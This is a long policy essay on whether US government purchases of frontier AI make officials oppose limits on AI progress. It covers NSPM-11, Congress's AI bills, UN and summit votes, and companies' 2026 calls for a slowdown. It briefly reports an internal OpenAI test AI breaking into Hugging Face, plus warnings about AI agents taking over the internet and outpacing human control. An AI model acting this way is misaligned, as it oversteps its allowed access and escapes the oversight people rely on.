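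He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" contrary to the four pillars. They can terminate for convenience or for default. A termination for default treats the supplier as having broken the contract and can leave it liable for the extra cost of a replacement. The rule also covers subcontractors, so it would apply to a model that reaches the military through another company's product, as Claude did through Palantir's.

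Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for "mission-critical applications", and the agency head must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Trump evidently expected that some agencies might need a supplier that broke his policy.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing in CFR's assessment of the memorandum, sees "more continuity than change" from NSM-25. That seems right for adoption and human responsibility, but the contract terms and the approach to testing changed substantially. Biden relied on a civilian standards body, whereas Trump told the defence and intelligence agencies to develop their own testing methods. The Commerce Secretary isn't among the 15 officials Trump addressed in NSPM-11.

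Most of these provisions protect access and control, which a freeze would hardly threaten. Two provisions concern future AI. Trump promised to accelerate "the development and use of AI for national security applications", and he ordered a plan for secure computing facilities to run "next-generation AI systems". An official who built those facilities would have some reason to want those systems developed. Trump also wrote of a "decisive and enduring" advantage over every adversary, which is a goal of staying ahead.

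### How suppliers used the same argument

AI companies were making the security argument to the government before they had large contracts with it. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic sent the White House their proposals for the Action Plan. Both warned about competition with China and asked the government to adopt more AI.

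The two companies differed on regulation. OpenAI wanted the federal government to shield developers from differing state laws, while Anthropic wanted the government to test models for security risks and tighten export controls on chips. Companies thus appealed to national security to sell AI and to argue for both less regulation and more oversight.

The companies' influence on officials is hard to separate from the officials' own views. The Pentagon's agreements later gave the suppliers a formal role in briefing it on where frontier AI was heading. But the administration had promised to win a race with China and didn't need OpenAI to persuade it that there was one. The suppliers probably did more to persuade officials that commercial models were the way to win. When the heads of the same companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026, the White House was much less receptive.

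### Security as a reason for control

The strongest evidence that security framing can favour control comes from the same administration. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that Trump officials dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI for months, and that their statements and actions changed markedly after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. They changed their approach because Mythos had unusual cyber abilities, and the change can be explained without any government purchase.

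Under the White House's June order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of cyber ability and after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies, and the government can help them choose which outside partners get it early. Access remains voluntary, and the Commerce Department's standards institute has only a consulting role.

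The NSA was already using Mythos by then, so one of the most eager users of frontier AI now helps decide who else gets early access. It could use this position to obtain better models sooner, or to argue that only a small group should have access to a dangerous one. Either would serve its work without requiring it to oppose every limit.

Protection against theft is similarly ambiguous. Trump made it stated policy in the June order. Three days later, in NSPM-11, he told agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to secure their most advanced models. Agencies could help vet employees, test defences and strengthen the physical security of data centres. They would also help resist malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. The government clearly regards the models as strategic assets, but better security would also make a limit easier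 to accept, because a rival would find it harder to advance by copying American models while American companies waited.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that the threat of theft is a reason to limit AI progress. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal, so even limiting only American companies would slow China somewhat. The paper's proposals followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI development.

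Extending the simple model of a buyer's choice, which treated the rival's progress as fixed, shows how strong this argument is. Suppose the rival copies a share c of the buyer's improvement, in addition to its own progress. In the same notation, the buyer then prefers a unilateral limit to no limit if K exceeds ug + w(1 − c)g.

With the same invented numbers as before (u = 1, w = 3, g = 10), the loss from the limit is 40 if the rival copies nothing and 25 if it copies half. The buyer with K = 12 would still refuse unless the rival copied more than about 93% of its progress. Copying considerably reduces the loss from a unilateral limit, but a government that cares a lot about its lead would usually need other reasons to accept one.

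### Whether the framing came before the purchases

The timing suggests that the national security framing came before the purchases. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before agencies could buy a commercial chatbot. NSM-25, issued in October 2024, also predates the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, although some agencies had begun using Claude earlier in 2024.

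Purchases do seem to have changed what the national security framing was used for. The fact sheet on NSPM-11 says the memorandum will speed up adoption "to meet surging demand". This is a nearly textbook case of policy feedback, in which agencies adopted AI, demand grew, and the President cited that demand as a reason for more adoption. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official who contributed to CFR's assessment with Horowitz, says the purpose of the whole directive is to manage the government's dependence on AI companies.

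But the clauses that most clearly reflect dependence, those on disabling systems and using several suppliers, came from a dispute over contract terms and barely address how quickly the next model should arrive. For premise 4 to hold, a stake in growth has to reach the top of government. So far, the clearest signs are that a stake in access and control has reached it.

### Congress and the administration

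Congress disagrees with much of the administration's approach, and its members use security arguments too. When the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs said that unchecked AI threatens national security, public safety and critical infrastructure (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). She wanted emergency authority to stop dangerous models.

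By December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Who would test models | Power over release | Power over the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary could block a model | Government could require bounds on growth in capabilities or on inputs to development |
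| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required for advanced models | No direct power |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models | No direct power, and no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, impose a limit on capability growth in the strict sense. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Companies would also have to keep a specified level of human oversight.

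All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which does not equip the military. The June order instead gives the main decision about a model to the NSA, which uses such models in its own work. If Allison is right that officials' views depend on their offices, the choice of agency matters a lot. A regulator in Commerce might still favour growth, because the department promotes American business, but its reasons would have little to do with what the Pentagon had bought.

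None of the bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, and most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act began in July with three sponsors from each party (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But Obernolte, the Republican who led it with Lori Trahan, has not formally joined her on the revised version. Senators' views range more widely. In September one proposed an AI kill switch and another wanted to ban superintelligence, but neither proposal had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

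A president can negotiate without waiting for Congress, but a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Congress could also change the president's incentives by passing a law that limits how fast American companies can advance AI. Refusing an international limit would then let foreign rivals move faster than American companies.

The administration both promotes and oversees AI. In October, Trump created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). In December, the task force and six companies agreed on deadlines under the companies' September accord with the White House. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year, with control standards and board reviews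 to follow in January (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). According to Faisal (2026), *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the accord carries no penalties for missing a deadline. The same article identifies the task force's chair as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

### A route from the agencies to the diplomats

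Clayton's office also has a role in the part of NSPM-11 that connects purchasing agencies most directly with foreign policy. Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to America's security, economy or competitiveness. The Secretary of State must then consult the director and develop a strategy for working with allies against these threats.

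In the same memorandum, Trump told the director to speed up the intelligence agencies' purchases of frontier models. The office now helps to buy the models, advises the State Department on which foreign AI policies are dangerous and, if Faisal is right, oversees the companies' safety promises. An intelligence director who believed the agencies needed better models could describe a foreign proposal for a compute cap as a threat to competitiveness, and the State Department would have to take that view into account.

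Premise 4 could plausibly come true this way, but the order only makes that possible. It doesn't mention limits on capability growth, and it covers dangers unrelated to such limits, such as a foreign government's use of AI for surveillance. Trump also set no deadline for the State Department's strategy, although he set one for most of the other tasks in the memorandum.

Direct evidence would be a document in which a purchasing agency asked diplomats to oppose a limit because the agency needed better models for its own work. NSPM-11 came from the President instead, and its instructions to the State Department would also make sense for a government that feared China's AI but had bought very little AI itself.

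## What the United States has said and how it has voted in international forums

American officials were arguing against international AI rules before the Pentagon had bought much frontier AI. At the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he was there to discuss AI opportunity and not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and promised that the United States would remain the leader in AI. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement, which about 60 countries endorsed, including China and India. The Pentagon announced its first frontier AI agreement, with OpenAI, in June 2025 and the other three in July.

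Those contracts came after Vance spoke in February, so they cannot have caused what he said. A few agencies had used Claude since 2024, but on far too small a scale to set a vice president's agenda. This timing counts against premise 5, that officials argue against limits abroad because purchases have given their government a stake in growth. A weaker form of the premise could still be true if the purchases strengthened a position that already existed.

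### From Paris to Pax Silica

The position was new in 2025. Under President Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley declaration of 2023, in which governments agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI. In March 2024 it sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and passed without a vote. Neither text would have slowed AI progress, but Biden's diplomats plainly thought international bodies were a proper place to discuss AI safety. Trump revoked Biden's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025 and ordered a plan to sustain American dominance (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The change came with a new government, as one would expect if ideology were the main cause.

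Two months after the July contracts, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He called the worry about "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation that endangered progress, and said he preferred to rely on free citizens and sovereign nations rather than bureaucratic management. The administration was willing, however, to use AI to help enforce the international ban on biological weapons. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to help verify compliance with that ban.

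In its clearest vote, in February 2026, the United States opposed the appointment of 40 members to a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly had created by consensus in August 2025. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel's job is to summarise research on AI's benefits and risks without prescribing policy, so it has no power to limit AI development.

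In the same month, the United States declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, although it had endorsed earlier versions. China also refused, and Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that the two refusals made other countries hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the difficulty a "prisoner's dilemma". Each state would be safer if all accepted restrictions, but none wants to be restricted while an enemy isn't.

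Two weeks later, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. But this time his government signed the closing declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading AI's benefits. The United States will evidently sign a multilateral text on AI if it agrees with the contents and the text is unenforceable.

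By June the administration had its own text, the Declaration on AI Opportunity. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg unveiled it in Washington at the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he urged governments to treat AI as an engine of economic growth rather than a technology in need of restriction. He also discouraged them from building every part of the supply chain at home, arguing that a country should judge its sovereignty by whether it can contribute to "tomorrow's breakthroughs". Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau dismissed "the myth of AI global governance", whether at the UN or at the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body that China promotes. He said that more than 20 countries supported the American initiative.

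Helberg's phrase about breakthroughs comes closer to expressing a stake in growth than anything Vance or Kratsios had said, because he valued AI for what it will do next. But he was speaking for a country that sells AI. "Governments didn't build the frontier of technology here," Landau added. "Our companies did." An exporter has good commercial reasons to discourage its allies from building rival products and from regulating the ones it wants to sell them, even if its own civil servants don't use AI.

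| Date | Forum | Proposal | US position | Before the July 2025 contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris AI summit | Non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined to sign | Yes |
| September 2025 | UN Security Council | Open debate on AI | Rejected "centralized control" | No, but before GenAI.mil opened |
| February 2026 | Military AI summit, Spain | Non-binding declaration on responsible use | Declined to sign | No |
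| February 2026 | UN General Assembly | Appointment of a scientific panel | Voted against | No |
| February 2026 | New Delhi AI summit | Voluntary declaration | Signed, but rejected global governance | No |
| June 2026 | Pax Silica summit | Declaration on AI Opportunity | Proposed it | No |

None of these texts would have capped training compute, slowed the improvement of models or held back a release. No limit on capability growth has come to a vote in any of these forums, so the United States has not voted against one. It has opposed both the bodies that might one day propose such a limit and several others that almost certainly would not.

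The United States opposed both a compute cap and a panel that summarises research, which suggests that it dislikes international oversight in general. If it were acting as a customer that wanted better models, it would have a reason to oppose the cap but little reason to oppose the panel. It might even welcome the panel, since the Pentagon gets some of its forecasts about frontier AI from the companies that sell the models.

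The record allows a rough test of whether purchases hardened the American position. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the Pentagon launched an AI portal that grew to about 1.7 million users. If that had mattered much to diplomats, we would expect them to use noticeably tougher language or give different reasons. But Kratsios already rejected global governance "totally" at the start of that year, and Trump used the same word at the end of it. The position had little room to harden, which limits what the comparison can prove.

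### What the suppliers asked for

In the summer of 2026, some of the government's suppliers began asking for a limit, starting with their employees. In July, AI from an internal test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and staff across the industry then signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wanted the government involved because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals. They wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time and verify that the slowdown was real.

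Alex Zhao, a signatory and research scientist at OpenAI, more or less predicted how governments would respond. He compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei published his call for a slowdown. Until then Anthropic had tried to get companies to compete on safety, but Amodei wrote that over the preceding months he had become convinced this was not enough. He added, "Progress will still seem fast." His most specific warning was that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

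*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, then asked for more than the three steps in his plan. She called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones, and she wanted Washington to stop sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access whatever its competitors did.

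Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Garekar reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Leaders of all four companies that signed frontier AI agreements with the Pentagon in 2025 (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) had therefore publicly supported slowing down.

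David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the government policing the industry and called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies wanted rules that would hold back newer ones. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were producing a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself.

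These suspicions matter less here than they seem to, because a company that is ahead may want a slowdown to keep its lead or because it is frightened, and either way it wants one. We would learn little from the government's reply only if the companies had asked for a slowdown they didn't want, expecting a refusal. Their behaviour is evidence against that. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of another new model on safety grounds. Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model".

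### Trump's answer

Trump rejected the idea within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters during a trip to Ireland, adding that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. On 14 September he telephoned Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, during a conference and told the audience that the alarm about AI was "a hoax". He asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

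A government that depended on these companies might well worry that it could lose access to their models if they went bankrupt. Trump instead cited their possible bankruptcy as a reason to doubt that the executives meant what they said.

On 22 September Trump took this position to the UN General Assembly. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him as totally rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", though the Justice Department would watch it closely. Earlier that day Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. In the remarks that Xinhua reported, Guterres did not ask for a cap on progress, so Trump was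 again rejecting something milder than a limit on capability growth.

Xi Jinping visited Washington the same week. The two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump wanted little more. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him on 29 September: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." He said there would be a winner and a loser, and no second place. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) presents this as a refusal to build on the summit's progress. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts even Xi's approach with Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is."

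That remark about China matters because a refusal to slow only American companies would reveal little. Trump was dealing with the one rival whose participation could make a limit mutual, and he still saw nothing to gain. His refusal therefore covers at least some mutual limits, although he had no detailed proposal to consider.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House offered the companies a voluntary accord instead. Trump signed it with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It sets out four steps. Each company would adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor check that they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber and colleagues. The companies also said they would work to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits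 Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The table shows the accord's terms and the agreement with Xi alongside what the suppliers had requested.

| What supplier companies asked for | What they had by the end of September |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Independent auditors of each company's controls |
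| Agreed limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries | Nothing |
| A law requiring tests, with power to block unsafe models | A sentence saying it "may make sense" to codify the voluntary steps over time |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | A channel with China for AI incidents |

The companies thus got a version of the part they could have carried out without the government, and some were already doing much of it. They got nothing on pace, which they couldn't achieve alone. Amodei signed anyway, but told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". He was still asking for legislation in his second essay, in November.

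The refusal was politically risky. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September found that 55% of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump's party faced midterm elections on 3 November. He must have had a fairly strong reason for his position, or else thought that few people would base their votes on the issue.

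### The lead, the economy and a missing reason

Trump's refusal rules out only a crude version of the lobbying explanation. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that train frontier models, and Huang, who was on the telephone call with Trump, has dismissed the risks of AI as overblown. AI executives and investors were among the largest donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president, and The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. These donations did not secure the slowdown that OpenAI's chief executive requested a year later, but they may have helped to bring about a government that prefers self-policing, which would suit a company that wants to choose its own pace.

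Trump gave two main reasons for refusing, the lead over China and economic growth.

The first is weaker than Trump made it sound. In the simple model of a buyer's choice, the choice depends on how much each side would improve from now on, while "we're leading by a lot" is a claim about how much each has already improved. Trump may have believed the gap would widen, but he did not argue that in these remarks.

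His argument about growth was better supported. Investment in data centres had lifted the American economy, and Axios estimated in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI. Much of that value depends on investors' hopes for better models. A credible limit on progress could therefore lower share prices enough for voters to notice, and a president has good reason to fear this whether or not the Pentagon uses ChatGPT.

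On the morning of 29 September, at a daylong event where officials celebrated what AI would do, Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that helps people use government services. Secretary of State Marco Rubio praised AI as a tool for his own department, saying that people might soon be able to apply for a first passport through the chatbot without visiting a processing center. Trump promised at the launch never to stifle AI, and justified the promise by the technology's importance to the economy and by the American lead. He did not say that the government needed better models for its own work, even though this was the occasion that best suited that argument.

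The fact that neither man mentioned procurement proves little on its own. But helping citizens get passports is a respectable motive, and neither had an obvious reason to hide it.

The administration's actions are more informative. A customer that needs better models loses just as much when a supplier slows down voluntarily as when a treaty forces it to. On 13 September Sacks told the companies that he supported their decision to be responsible if their unreleased models scared them, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He no longer held the AI post, but he had shaped much of the administration's policy. OpenAI then halted a rollout the day before the White House meeting, and Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Neither man reacted as a customer impatient for better models would. OpenAI's decision met the first condition of the sharper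 test proposed earlier, in which a supplier withholds a model and its government customer presses for delivery. There is no public sign that the government pressed OpenAI, although a call from the Pentagon would probably not have become public.

The June export order had also interrupted the government's own supply by cutting off the NSA's access to Mythos. Officials blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because they feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Garekar describes this as proof that the White House has a "kill switch". The administration is therefore willing to impose some restraints on frontier AI at home, and it objects much more consistently to restraints that someone else would control.

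### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

In 2026, states came close to negotiating binding rules on AI in only one forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and an expert group finished three years of work on 5 September. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the group's final report "significantly watered down", but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules. The review conference that opened on 16 November had to decide whether to begin negotiations.

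In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States proposed that the expert group spend five more years on a non-binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). American officials argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that states can adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as the technology changes. They added that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the countries that ratified it. They also denied that anyone had shown the weapons to be inherently indiscriminate.

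Russia opposed a binding mandate too. Le Poidevin (2026) noted in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that Russia and the United States are both major arms producers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 supporters halfway through the conference in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It claims 130 supporters worldwide, which must include some countries outside the convention, and about a dozen opponents.

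The CCW decides by consensus, so a dozen was more than enough. The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, with the parties agreeing to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), conference president Julien Thoni said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, adds that states must elaborate the instrument by consensus and that it may carry no legal obligations.

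AFP's headline presents this as progress and Bot Mutiny's presents it as failure, and both are partly right. The majority got a start and a two-year timetable instead of the five years Washington had proposed. The United States and Russia avoided any commitment to a binding treaty, and either can still block one. The Guardian attributed the collapse of the stronger mandate to Russian objections, so it is unclear whether the United States would have blocked it alone.

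The United States opposed a weapons treaty long before the Pentagon signed its contracts. The previous review conference, in December 2021, also ended without an agreement (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). Amnesty International UK blamed Russian and American opposition. Biden was president then, and ChatGPT was still a year from release. His diplomats had offered a non-binding code of conduct, similar to what Trump's diplomats offered in 2026.

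The US position has hardened somewhat since then. The United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but against one in late 2025. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, Trump also promised in his 2025 National Security Strategy that America would dominate in such weapons. This shift followed the July contracts, but it also followed a change of president, and Trump's views on military power are a simpler explanation than the Pentagon's use of chatbots.

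Even a clear American veto in Geneva would be weak evidence about limits on capability growth, because a weapons treaty restricts how AI is used rather than how capable it becomes. If every state banned autonomous weapons, OpenAI could still train its next model on schedule, and the Pentagon could still use it for intelligence and logistics. Many autonomous weapons don't need a frontier model, since a drone can find a tank with a small program trained to recognise vehicles. Armed forces also dislike rules about their weapons for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the fear that an enemy will ignore the rules.

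A rough calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a government hostile to limits on AI progress has a 90% chance of opposing a weapons treaty, and a government open to such limits has a 70% chance because its generals also dislike the treaty. Someone who starts with even odds that a government is hostile to limits should raise that probability only to 56% after seeing it oppose the treaty. If states instead voted on a compute cap, and the same two governments had a 90% and a 20% chance of opposing it, a "no" vote would raise the probability from 50% to 82%.

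The two subjects overlap a little. The Pentagon demands that its AI suppliers permit "any lawful use", and a treaty would narrow what counts as lawful if the United States ratified it. American officials also warned in their working paper against measures that would "hamper responsible innovation", and they could make the same argument against a compute cap.

They defended that innovation mainly by citing military experience. They wrote that the way states already use autonomy in weapons shows it can reduce the risk to civilians, so restricting it would defeat the convention's humanitarian purpose. American diplomats are evidently willing to tell other governments, in an official text, that their armed forces use a technology and should be free to develop it further. That makes it somewhat more telling that Vance, Kratsios, Helberg and Trump, in speeches about AI in general, relied instead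 on the American lead, free enterprise and economic growth.

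## Whether other governments that buy frontier AI take the same position

American officials have defended their position abroad mainly by citing the country's economy and its lead in AI. If buying frontier AI also influenced a government's position, other governments that buy it should have moved towards the American position, and the heaviest buyers should have moved furthest. The United Kingdom, Germany, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), France and China all use frontier models in government, and all took public positions on AI in 2026.

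Britain, Germany and the UAE get their most capable models from American companies, so the US government can interrupt their supply. France and China have domestic suppliers. A government with a domestic supplier gains taxes, jobs and military standing when that supplier improves, even if the government buys nothing. Its opposition to a limit would therefore be weak evidence that purchases cause opposition, so governments that buy from foreign companies are a better test.

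A state can also support international oversight without supporting a limit on AI progress. It may want other governments or independent experts to test models, receive reports of incidents or check a developer's work, and still want models to improve as fast as possible.

### Britain's agreements with American companies

Britain's best-known agreements with AI companies don't oblige it to buy anything. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Amodei signed the first, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February 2025. It is voluntary, has no legal force and leaves later purchasing decisions open. The government mentioned no financial terms and planned similar deals with Anthropic's rivals, according to Fortune (2025). It reached one with OpenAI that July. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*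 has the same disclaimer and provides for the two sides to exchange technical information about models' capabilities and risks.

It is hard to say what these texts have produced. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed to any measurable deliverables. He referred the questioner to the published memoranda (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

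The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* covers the use of AI in defence and says that cooperation with Cohere, a Canadian company, might include "informing the development of policy positions". Like the Pentagon's briefings from its suppliers, this would let a company shape official views before anyone depended on its product. However, the memorandum is unenforceable and mentions such cooperation only as a possibility.

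Britain also uses the products. The Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 staff in October 2025. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* reports a deal in which Google Cloud offered civil servants free training while the government rolled out Google's services. Free training, like a $1 licence, is a cheap way for a supplier to get officials used to its products. So far, Britain looks like a small customer compared with the Pentagon.

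Britain at first appeared to agree with Washington on oversight. *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025) reported that both governments refused to sign the main declaration of the February 2025 summit. Britain refused two days before Kyle signed the memorandum with Anthropic, so the memorandum can't have caused the refusal. The two governments also had nearly opposite reasons. Vance thought the summits focused too much on safety, whereas a British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

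In September 2026 Britain was still cautious. Narayan said countries should "harden and build defenses" against frontier risk (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). When a member of the House of Lords asked what talks the government was holding about international regulation of superintelligent AI, the Foreign Office replied that existing British regulators deal with most AI at the point of use, and that Britain shares information on frontier models with its partners (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Britain also chairs an international network of bodies that test advanced AI. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

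Prime Minister Andy Burnham went much further on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement when Britain chairs it in 2027.

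The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for this agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact. Under these guardrails, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents, and independent experts should check their work. AI should also serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

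None of these guardrails is a limit on capability growth, although the first could become one. The institute warned in its letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A government that applied the first guardrail strictly would have to stop developers from building such systems until that evidence existed. Burnham did not draw that conclusion in public.

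Britain therefore became a bigger customer between February 2025 and November 2026 while moving towards oversight, the opposite of what we would expect if purchases made states oppose limits. Other things changed too. Burnham took office in July 2026, and a cyberattack took services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before he spoke. He said the attack appeared to have used AI, and American officials had already been worried about that danger.

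### Germany and the UAE

German public bodies have bought AI from both German and foreign companies. The state of Baden-Württemberg adopted F13, an office assistant built with the German company Aleph Alpha. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced that they would offer OpenAI's models to the public sector from 2026 through an SAP subsidiary. The announcement did not commit the German government to any spending.

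Abu Dhabi, the largest of the emirates, has been more ambitious. In January 2025 it set aside 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion, or more than $800 per resident) to make its government "AI-native" by 2027, with Microsoft and the local company G42 among its suppliers. Much of the money pays for cloud systems and ordinary automation, so the total overstates spending on frontier models, but few governments have announced plans to rebuild so much of their work around AI.

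Germany and the UAE nonetheless supported fairly demanding oversight. On 21 September 2026, the day before Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the UAE's foreign minister were among more than 20 leaders who signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

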